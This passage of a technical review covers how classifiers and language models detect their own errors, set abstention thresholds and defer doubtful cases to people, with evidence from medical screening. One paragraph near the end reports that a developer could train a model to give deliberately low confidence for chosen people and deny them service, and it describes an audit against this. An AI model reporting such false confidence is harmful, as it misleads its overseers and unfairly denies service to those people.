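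Longer lists also tend to contain classes that are hard to tell apart. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, give the example of an American Eskimo dog that CLIP confidently labelled a Siberian husky. They also matched images to captions, using the other captions in the batch as the wrong answers, and found that errors became harder to detect as the batch grew.

CLIP can be very inaccurate on specialised images, and MSP is often less useful on them. On satellite photographs, where CLIP was right 35.8% of the time, MSP had an AUROC of 64.1%, compared with 89.9% on CIFAR-10. Low accuracy doesn't fully explain this, since MSP's AUROC was 75.7% on aircraft models, where CLIP was right only 18.1% of the time.

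The wording of the prompt also matters. When Dong and colleagues replaced "a photo of a" with "an image of a", the AUROC of their own score rose from 90.5% to 93.4% on a collection of everyday objects and from 95.1% to 95.6% on flowers. The first gain is larger than many that new methods achieve, although they describe their method as robust to wording. Part of the difference may come from changes in CLIP's answers.

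### Adding labelled images

Dong and colleagues check CLIP's answer against examples of the predicted class. For each class, they average the features that DINOv2, a separate image network, extracts from 16 labelled images. The confidence score is MSP plus the similarity between the new image and the average for its predicted class. This raised the average AUROC on the ten specialised datasets from 82.2% to 87.0%, although the similarity alone scored 77.2%. AUROC rose by nine points on flowers but hardly at all on cars.

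When Dong and colleagues also used the same labelled images for classification, average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 76.3%. AUROC fell to 84.3%, but AURC (times 1,000) improved from 168 to 112. A user who has these images would usually be better off with the more accurate classifier, even though its remaining errors are harder to find.

Lafon and colleagues train a second network on labels that mark whether each of CLIP's predictions was correct. It receives the features of the image, the predicted class and a weighted mixture of all the class prompts, so it can take close alternatives into account. ConfidNet had too few errors to learn from, but CLIP makes enough mistakes to avoid this problem. On ImageNet, the second network raised AUROC from 80.8% to 89.5%, and it beat MSP on FPR95 with only 2.5% of the training data.

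This advantage mostly disappeared when the second network was trained without labels from the task. After training on 12 million captioned images from the web, it had an average FPR95 of 68.6% on 12 other datasets, against 70.5% for MSP. In the results reported by Lafon and colleagues, it did worse than MSP on four of the 12, including cars, where FPR95 rose from 73.4% to 84.1%, although they state that it beat MSP on all 12.

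*FailSAE* (2026) trains a second network on CLIP's internal features to detect failures and identify their type. This network classifies each case as a correct answer, an error on a familiar image, an unfamiliar image or a deliberate attack.

### Training on ambiguous crops

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*, use a few labelled images to adjust the prompts instead. Their method builds on CoOp, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with lists of numbers that it learns from the labelled images. Training then has three further steps:

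1. Crop each training image at random several times and compare the crops with the prompt for the true class. The most similar crop serves as an ordinary training example. The least similar one, which may show mostly background, serves as an artificial ambiguous example.
2. Learn some "negative" prompts that contain no class name. A negative loss pulls the ambiguous crops toward these prompts and away from every class.
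3. Push the negative prompts apart from one another, so that they cover different kinds of ambiguity.

After training, the user discards the negative prompts and ranks answers by MSP. The table shows results on ImageNet. Its second row comes from Dong and colleagues, who used the same version of CLIP.

| Method | Labelled images per class | AUROC | AURC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
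| CLIP, baseline of Zeng and colleagues | 0 | 69.69% | 207.1 | 81.52% | 66.72% |
| CLIP, MSP at a temperature of 0.01 | 0 | 81.00% | 139.0 | 72.74% | 66.68% |
| CoOp | 1 | 81.58% | 124.8 | 70.53% | 68.59% |
| Ambiguous crops | 1 | 81.85% | 121.4 | 70.78% | 68.99% |
| CoOp | 16 | 82.83% | 104.0 | 69.44% | 71.44% |
| Ambiguous crops | 16 | 83.07% | 100.6 | 67.65% | 72.01% |

The 13-point AUROC gain over the first row is misleading. That baseline is almost identical to maximum concept matching, and Zeng and colleagues give 1 as their default temperature, so the baseline's temperature probably made it weak. The gain over the second row is about two points, mostly from CoOp.

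The ambiguous crops themselves add about a quarter of a point of AUROC. With 16 images per class, higher accuracy accounts for roughly half of the improvement in AURC over CoOp. In a test with four images per class, adding the negative loss to ordinary training lowered AUROC from 82.41% to 82.25%, and the third step then raised it to 82.54%. Differences this small are weak evidence that artificial ambiguity helps.

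The stronger argument for the method is how little data it needs. On CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 93.1% after prompt training on a few images per class. FMFP, the flat-minimum method from Zhu and colleagues, reached 94.8% with the full training set, though on a different network.

### Combining video, motion and sound

Some classifiers combine several inputs about the same event. A model that recognises human actions may use a video together with its optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, from March 2026, adds a classifier for each input to this kind of model, to compare the confidence from the combined inputs with the confidence from each input alone.

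The combined MSP was sometimes lower than the MSP from one of the inputs. This happened more often when the answer was wrong, probably because the inputs disagreed, with a reported increase of 22% to 52% across four datasets. But wrong answers tend to have a low combined MSP anyway, so the pattern doesn't show that comparing it with the single-input MSPs adds any information.

The method, ACR, penalises these drops during training:

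penalty = ½ × max(0, video MSP − combined MSP) + ½ × max(0, motion MSP − combined MSP)

If the MSPs are 0.90 for video, 0.70 for motion and 0.55 for the combination, the penalty is 0.25. The penalty discourages low combined confidence, even though such cases are often errors. The proposed explanation for why this helps is that the ordinary loss already lowers the combined confidence in a wrong answer, so the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to lower the confidence of the overconfident prediction from a single input. The results fit this explanation. On HMDB51, a collection of short clips from films and YouTube, the penalty lowered the average combined confidence of wrong answers from 0.80 to 0.63 and raised that of correct answers from 0.95 to 0.96.

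The theoretical argument for the penalty is weaker. It relies on the fact that extra information can't increase uncertainty on average, but it can in individual cases. For example, if a video appears to show someone running but the optical flow shows almost no movement, a good model should become less confident.

ACR also creates artificial failures by swapping a block of 32 to 256 features between the two inputs. If it swaps 64, a quarter of the maximum, the training label becomes 75% the true action and 25% an extra "outlier" class. This resembles OpenMix but needs no outside data. The table gives results for video and optical flow, with answers again ranked by MSP after training.

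| Dataset | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, best rival | AUROC, ACR | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 88.3% | 90.4% | 92.0% | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 76.5% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| HAC | 89.3% | 89.8% | 91.5% | 82.1% | 84.9% |
| Kinetics-600 | 87.3% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 81.2% | 81.5% |

ACR improved both ranking and accuracy on all four datasets. On HMDB51, AURC fell from 29.6 to 20.0, and only about 15% of that fall came from making fewer errors. The penalty alone raised AUROC to 90.3%, swapping alone to 90.6%, and the two together to 92.0%. Setting features to zero instead of swapping them still gave 91.2%, so how the artificial failures are created seems to matter less than having some.

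HAC, which shows people, animals and cartoon characters performing seven actions, was the only dataset used to test sound. With video and sound, ACR raised AUROC from 86.3% to 89.7% but lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 86.7%. The reported percentages imply a test set of about 218 clips, so each HAC result for video with another input is based on only about 25 to 40 misclassified clips.

### Three scores for a language model

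A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Three common methods turn these probabilities into a confidence score for a multiple-choice question.

The first is the probability of the chosen option, which is closest to MSP. *UQMIA* (2026), which tested 20 language models on questions about medical imaging, applied softmax to the logits of the four answer letters and used the largest value. *I-CALM* (2026) used the chosen letter's probability among all possible tokens instead. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.45 and the other three letters a combined 0.05, the score is 0.90 with *UQMIA*'s method and 0.45 with *I-CALM*'s.

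To get the second score, P(True), the user shows the model the question again with its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads off the probability the model assigns to "true".

The third is a confidence that the model writes in words or numbers. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes three versions: one number written with the answer, two candidate answers with a probability for each, or a list of candidates with probabilities that must sum to one. A single number is the simplest to read, but the model may base that number only on the answer it already ranks highest.

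Small differences in procedure make published comparisons of these scores hard to interpret. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that some earlier studies don't specify exactly which answer text they scored or how they combined the probabilities of several tokens.

### Early results on self-evaluation

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True) and tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the prompt showed lettered options. Calibration generally improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

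Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse, because the models chose it too rarely. An option's probability measures how it compares with the others on the list, so it can be high even when every option is poor. P(True) is computed for one answer at a time, so it should be less affected by this problem.

P(True) was well calibrated when the models judged options that people had written. Judging their own free-form answers was harder, and without solved examples P(True) was usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. The multiple-choice results also concern calibration, so they don't show how well either score finds errors.

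### Option probability against P(True)

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared AUROC directly on five small open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks included ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Phalod scored the full text of each option either by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens or by averaging them so that long options aren't at a disadvantage.

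The two methods can give different answers. Suppose one option has two tokens and a total log probability of −4, and another has eight tokens and a total of −8. Using the totals, the model chooses the first option with an MSP of 0.98. The averages per token are −2 and −1, so using them, the model chooses the second option with an MSP of 0.73.

| Model | ARC, average | ARC, P(True) | ARC, total | TruthfulQA, average | TruthfulQA, P(True) | TruthfulQA, total |
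|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 88.6% | 75.3% | 59.3% | 66.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 55.7% | 76.5% | 69.3% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 63.4% |
| Phi-2 | 54.7% | 75.9% | 69.3% | 59.0% | 60.8% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 51.1% | 46.3% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 48.4% | 52.5% | 53.7% | 56.2% | 36.3% | 50.3% |

P(True) was clearly better than the average on the science questions for the first three models. The total was much harder to beat, and it outperformed P(True) for every model on TruthfulQA. Phalod suggests that a model can detect a reasoning error more easily than a convincing falsehood, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. On TruthfulQA, changing the wording of the P(True) prompt raised Qwen-1.5B from 54.8% to 62.0%.

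The comparison with the total isn't entirely fair, because P(True) was applied to the answers selected by the average. The error rates at 80% coverage imply that selecting answers by the total was more accurate on ARC for the first three models. That helps explain why Phi-2 had a higher AUROC with P(True) but a better AURC with the total (233 against 275). Applying P(True) to the answers selected by the total would better test whether the extra step is worthwhile.

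The results for the weakest models are hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and TinyLlama answered about 28% of the ARC questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The DeepSeek model was trained to reason at length, but here it had to score the options without doing so.

### Confidence stated in words

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026) compares stated confidence with P(True) on larger models. For a DeepSeek model, AUROC was 95.6% for stated confidence and 92.0% for P(True). For a Sonnet model, P(True) did better, with 95.9% against 93.7% for stated confidence. These figures come from only 99 trivia questions per model, with free-form answers. DeepSeek answered 90.9% of them correctly, so its AUROCs depend on nine errors. DeepSeek's P(True) averaged 77.6%, far below its accuracy, but still ranked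 answers well.

Stated confidence also seems to reflect more than token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a Gemma model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 71%. The model's internal activity just after the answer explained a further 38% of the variation in stated confidence after accounting for the answer's token probabilities. This does not show that the additional influence makes stated confidence better at finding errors.

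### Model size, hard questions and ensembles

In the appendix of *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot extend their image experiments to multiple-choice questions. They tested two sizes of Gemma 3 on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. They used the MSP of the first answer token as the confidence score.

| Model | Accuracy, ARC | E-AURC, ARC | Accuracy, MMLU | E-AURC, MMLU |
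|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 56.2% | 0.114 | 59.6% | 0.107 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 68.9% | 0.091 | 74.5% | 0.082 |

The larger model was more accurate and closer to a perfect ordering. When the MMLU questions were split into quarters by how well people and language models agreed on them, the smaller Gemma's E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest.

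Rabanser and Papernot attribute this contrast to unavoidable noise in the questions, but differences in accuracy alone could produce much of it. Even with random confidence scores, a model that is right 98% of the time has an E-AURC of only about 0.02. The figure for the noisiest quarter does show that MSP was of little use on those questions, because random scores can't give more than 0.37 at any accuracy.

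As with images, temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking. An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of the smaller model improved both. The single model did not have this fine-tuning, which may account for some of the improvement.

### The effect of post-training

Developers turn a text-prediction model into an assistant through post-training, which often rewards answers that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that this made their models look badly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. If post-training had only multiplied every logit by 2.5, this correction would also restore the original ranking exactly. But good calibration doesn't rule out other changes. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive training might do damage that a temperature can't repair.

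*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) studied 14 models post-trained for chat. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) was consistently miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, but in models that answered well, it was still lower for wrong answers than for right ones. MSP also distinguished wrong answers from right ones better in more accurate models, but accuracy did not correlate with calibration error.

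These results suggest that error detection can still work after post-training, but they are indirect evidence of how much post-training changes it. A direct test would measure a model's AUROC and accuracy on the same questions before and after post-training.

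## Setting a threshold and passing flagged cases to people

Once answers are ranked by confidence, the user needs a threshold to decide which ones a person should check. Chow's rule gives one if the scores are calibrated and the user can quantify how bad an error is relative to a rejection. Users who can't quantify this may still know what error rate they can tolerate, or how many cases their staff can review.

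Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, point out that AUROC can't help with this choice because it covers all thresholds at once. They pick the threshold with the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the flags match the actual errors:

MCC = (caught errors × accepted correct answers − false alarms × missed errors) / √(all flagged × all accepted × all errors × all correct answers)

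A perfect detector has an MCC of 1, and by convention one that flags nothing has an MCC of 0. On Gogulapati's test images, a detector that flagged 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, would have an MCC of 0.56, even though it would be no more accurate than one that flags nothing.

Johnsen and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier that was 97% accurate on 1,000 test images. The detector flagged about 26 images and had an MCC of 0.48, which works out to roughly 14 correct flags and 16 missed errors. MCC balances missed errors against false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate among the accepted answers.

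### Guaranteeing an error rate

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method for searching for a threshold that meets a maximum error rate chosen by the user. A threshold can have a low error rate on held-out data by luck, so the method calculates the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with the results.

Suppose the threshold accepts n held-out answers, of which e are wrong. If the true error rate among accepted answers were b, the chance of seeing e errors or fewer would be the binomial tail

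sum over j from 0 to e of C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. The upper bound is the value of b that makes this chance equal to δ, the chance of a false guarantee that the user will accept.

If none of the n accepted answers is wrong, the sum reduces to (1 − b)^n. For 1,000 accepted answers and δ = 0.05, solving (1 − b)^1000 = 0.05 gives b ≈ 0.003. The user can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 0.3%.

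That holds for one threshold chosen in advance. Trying several gives luck more chances, so the bound has to be looser. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure searches as follows:

1. Sort the held-out answers by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Calculate the upper bound for the answers it accepts.
3. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more answers. Otherwise, raise it.
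4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

With 5,000 held-out answers, the search takes 13 steps, and the procedure divides δ by 13 to compensate. This raises the upper bound on the error rate from 0.3% to 0.55% for a threshold that accepts 1,000 answers with no errors.

The proof has a gap, because it treats the 13 thresholds as fixed in advance when each one depends on the results from the one before. This matters less if the true error rate always falls as the threshold rises. A user can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on one set of examples and calculating the bound once on another, with no need to divide δ.

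Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure with MSP as the score and δ = 0.001. They chose each threshold on half of the evaluation images and checked it on the other half. The table shows some of the results on the second half.

| Dataset and network | Target error rate | Actual error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.87% | 21.3% |
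| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.13% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.64% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 4.74% | 48.8% |

Every threshold Geifman and El-Yaniv tried met its target, but the upper bounds they report are too low for the 99.9% confidence they state. In the first row of their table, the threshold accepted about 3,911 of the 5,000 images used to choose it, and about 31 of those were misclassified. They report an upper bound of 0.99%, but their formula gives about 1.5%. Guaranteeing at most 1% error with 99.9% confidence would require a stricter threshold, and coverage would be lower than in the table.

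The guarantee also assumes that future inputs are independent draws from the same source as the held-out data. A thousand frames from one video are weaker evidence than a thousand separate photographs. If the source changes, the guarantee may no longer hold. For example, a threshold set on tissue images from one hospital is not guaranteed to work on images from another.

### Doubt about the answer and risk of disease

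Many medical networks output one number, the estimated chance of disease, which a clinic can use to route cases by risk or by confidence. Suppose three screening images have estimated cancer risks of 1%, 50% and 97%. Routing by risk sends the second and third to a doctor, while routing by confidence sends only the second, because estimates near 0% or 100% indicate high confidence. The third patient still needs a doctor because the estimated risk is high.

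Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated routing by confidence. Their network scores each breast screen from 0 to 1 for signs of cancer. It labels screens below a lower threshold normal and those above an upper threshold suspicious, and refers the rest to a radiologist. They tested this on past screens from two German sites that hadn't supplied training data, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. For the referred screens, they used the decisions radiologists had made at the time.

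| Who decides | Cancers found | Normal screens cleared | Correctly tagged normal by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, more automation | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist overall, but the combination beat both because the AI was very accurate on the screens where its confidence was high. This is a best case, because the simulation counts only cancers that screening had found, so it doesn't measure how the system handles cancers that both original readers missed. It also assumes that no radiologist overrules the AI's confident answers. Vara, the company that makes the system, funded the study.

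### Deferring only when a person would do better

A doubtful answer is worth passing to a person only if the person is more likely to get it right. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that learns which AI scores meet this condition. It learns from past cases that include the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the known diagnosis. For example, if the AI was right in 80% of past cases with scores near 0.3 and clinicians were right in 90%, CoDoC passes new cases with similar scores to clinicians. If the AI did better than clinicians near 0.9, CoDoC uses the AI's answer for those scores. The full method weighs errors on sick and healthy patients separately. It also smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which helped when there were fewer than 1,000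 past cases to learn from.

Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with the usual process of two readers and, if needed, an arbitrator, on screens from 25,856 women in England. The usual process found 67.6% of cancers and cleared 96.1% of women without cancer. CoDoC, which deferred some cases to that process, found 68.3% and cleared 96.9%, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, though these figures imply about 20%. The detection rates are lower than Leibig's partly because the English data include cancers found up to 39 months later, which makes the test harder.

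Deferring cases to people doesn't always improve on the AI alone. Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial tuberculosis systems on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, using half to fit CoDoC and half to test it. For three systems, deferring some X-rays to radiologists cleared between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points more of the people without tuberculosis than the AI did alone. The two most accurate systems gained nothing. They barely improved even when the researchers fitted CoDoC to the test answers and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer, so a better deferral rule based on the same scores wouldn't have helped either.

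Smaller studies also report large reductions in experts' workload. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added uncertainty estimates to learned deferral. For detecting fluid around the lungs, this cut the share of patients sent to experts from 69% to 36%, with F1 unchanged at 0.96. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports 73.7% to 92.0% fewer radiologist assessments when staging liver scarring. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the network was better at recognising early scarring, a difference that deferral can exploit.

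In industrial systems there may be no time to ask a person. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, instead use a monitor that rejects doubtful outputs, so the surrounding system receives no answer rather than a possibly wrong one. The system can detect the missing answer and respond, for instance by stopping a machine. The researchers tested the monitor on benchmarks, not in a working factory, using 35 datasets and more than 20 classifiers. In some cases it rejected every error, but the value of that result depends on how many correct answers it also rejected.

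### Use in a national screening programme

Much stronger evidence comes from the German breast screening programme, which used a later version of Leibig's system. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged some screens as normal. If a radiologist called a screen normal that the software had rated highly suspicious, the software showed an alert prompting a second look.

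After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI support and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could also be due to chance.

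Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, so this wasn't a randomised trial. They used the viewer more often for examinations that the AI had classified as normal. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this and for which radiologists read the examination, but other differences between the two groups of examinations may remain.

The study also didn't test abstention itself, since radiologists still read every screen, but it does show how they treated the AI's confident answers. They saw alerts on 2,233 screens and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Leibig's simulation had assumed that they would accept every alert. The AI tagged 154,891 screens in the supported group as normal, but radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. Automating those decisions would have missed the 20 cancers and spared 1,885 women a recall that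 found no cancer. Eisemann and colleagues simulated full automation of the normal tags and calculated that cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15.0% lower.

### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

An error rate that holds on average may not hold for every group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstaining on doubtful inputs raised average accuracy on all five datasets tested, but could lower accuracy for the group where it was already lowest.

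Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a network trained on chest X-rays can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

Suppose each answer has a signed confidence, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. This confidence follows a bell curve with an average of 1.5 in a group of 900 people and −0.25 in a group of 100, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Nobody knows the sign in advance, so the user accepts answers whose confidence is at least 1 in absolute value.

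| Group | Right / wrong, all answers | Accuracy | Right / wrong, accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger (900) | 840 / 60 | 93% | 622 / 6 | 99% |
| Smaller (100) | 40 / 60 | 40% | 11 / 23 | 32% |
| Everyone | 880 / 120 | 88% | 633 / 29 | 96% |

The threshold removes the answers nearest zero, which include most of the wrong answers in the larger group. In the smaller group, the curve is centred on the wrong side of zero, so the threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including this one, a higher threshold always raises the accuracy of the remaining answers in a group that starts above 50% accuracy and always lowers it in a group that starts below 50%.

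On CelebA, where the network predicted hair colour from celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the network abstained more. A group's accuracy can also rise while the group falls further behind others. On MultiNLI, where the network classified how two sentences relate, answering only the half of cases with the highest confidence raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

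Jones and colleagues tried to fix the gap between groups before setting a threshold. They used group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the network to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. With this training, the worst group's accuracy rose consistently as the network abstained more, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires group labels for the training data, which developers often don't have.

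Learned deferral may help without group labels. Among women over 70, the AI cleared fewer healthy women than the human reader did. CoDoC never received the women's ages, but it deferred more often for this group. It made up much of the AI's shortfall there but didn't outperform the reader.

A developer could also create a gap on purpose. Rabanser shows in his thesis that someone can train a model to report artificially low confidence for chosen people, and so deny them service while overall accuracy stays high. As a defence, he proposes a calibration audit, with cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one in use. If a model reports 60% confidence for a group but is right about them 95% of the time, the audit would expose the mismatch, provided the test data include enough of those people.

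### How people respond to a flagged case

The accuracy of the whole system depends on the people who receive the flagged cases:

system accuracy = coverage × accuracy on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × people's accuracy on flagged cases

If the network answers 80% of cases with 98% accuracy and people get 85% of the rest right, overall accuracy is 95.4%. If people's accuracy on the flagged cases drops to 75%, overall accuracy falls to 93.4%, even though the network and its threshold haven't changed. Leibig's and Dvijotham's simulations take people's accuracy on flagged cases from decisions that clinicians made without knowing that any AI had deferred to them.

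Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether telling people about an AI system's deferral or prediction affects their accuracy. Participants looked for animals in 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, all of which the AI had deferred. They saw no message for a quarter of the photographs. For the rest, they were told that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, or both. People were significantly more accurate when they knew about the deferral but didn't see the prediction.

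Hiding the AI's prediction is one tested remedy, but the study's design favoured it. Bondi and colleagues balanced the photographs so that the AI was right on only half of them, no better than chance. An AI that is right on 70% of the cases it defers might still give useful advice.

Experiments with clinicians are less encouraging about telling people when a model defers. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an AI system gave predictions for some of a patient's findings and withheld them for others. Withholding doubtful predictions reduced the harm from clinicians following bad advice, but it also led them to miss more conditions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarises the evidence more starkly, reporting that clinicians who are told a model abstained miss more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model.

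Clinicians who see a partial list of findings may take the omission of the rest as reassurance, which could explain the difference from the Serengeti study. Experience may matter too, since the harm appeared only in clinicians who were new to AI. This suggests that training could help, though the clinician study didn't test any.

Another option is to let people decide first. Leibig and colleagues' design gives radiologists no AI opinion on the referred screens, to avoid swaying them. The German programme showed its alerts only after a radiologist had called a screen normal. Eisemann and colleagues didn't compare this order with showing the alert from the start, so we don't know how much it contributed to the extra cancers found.
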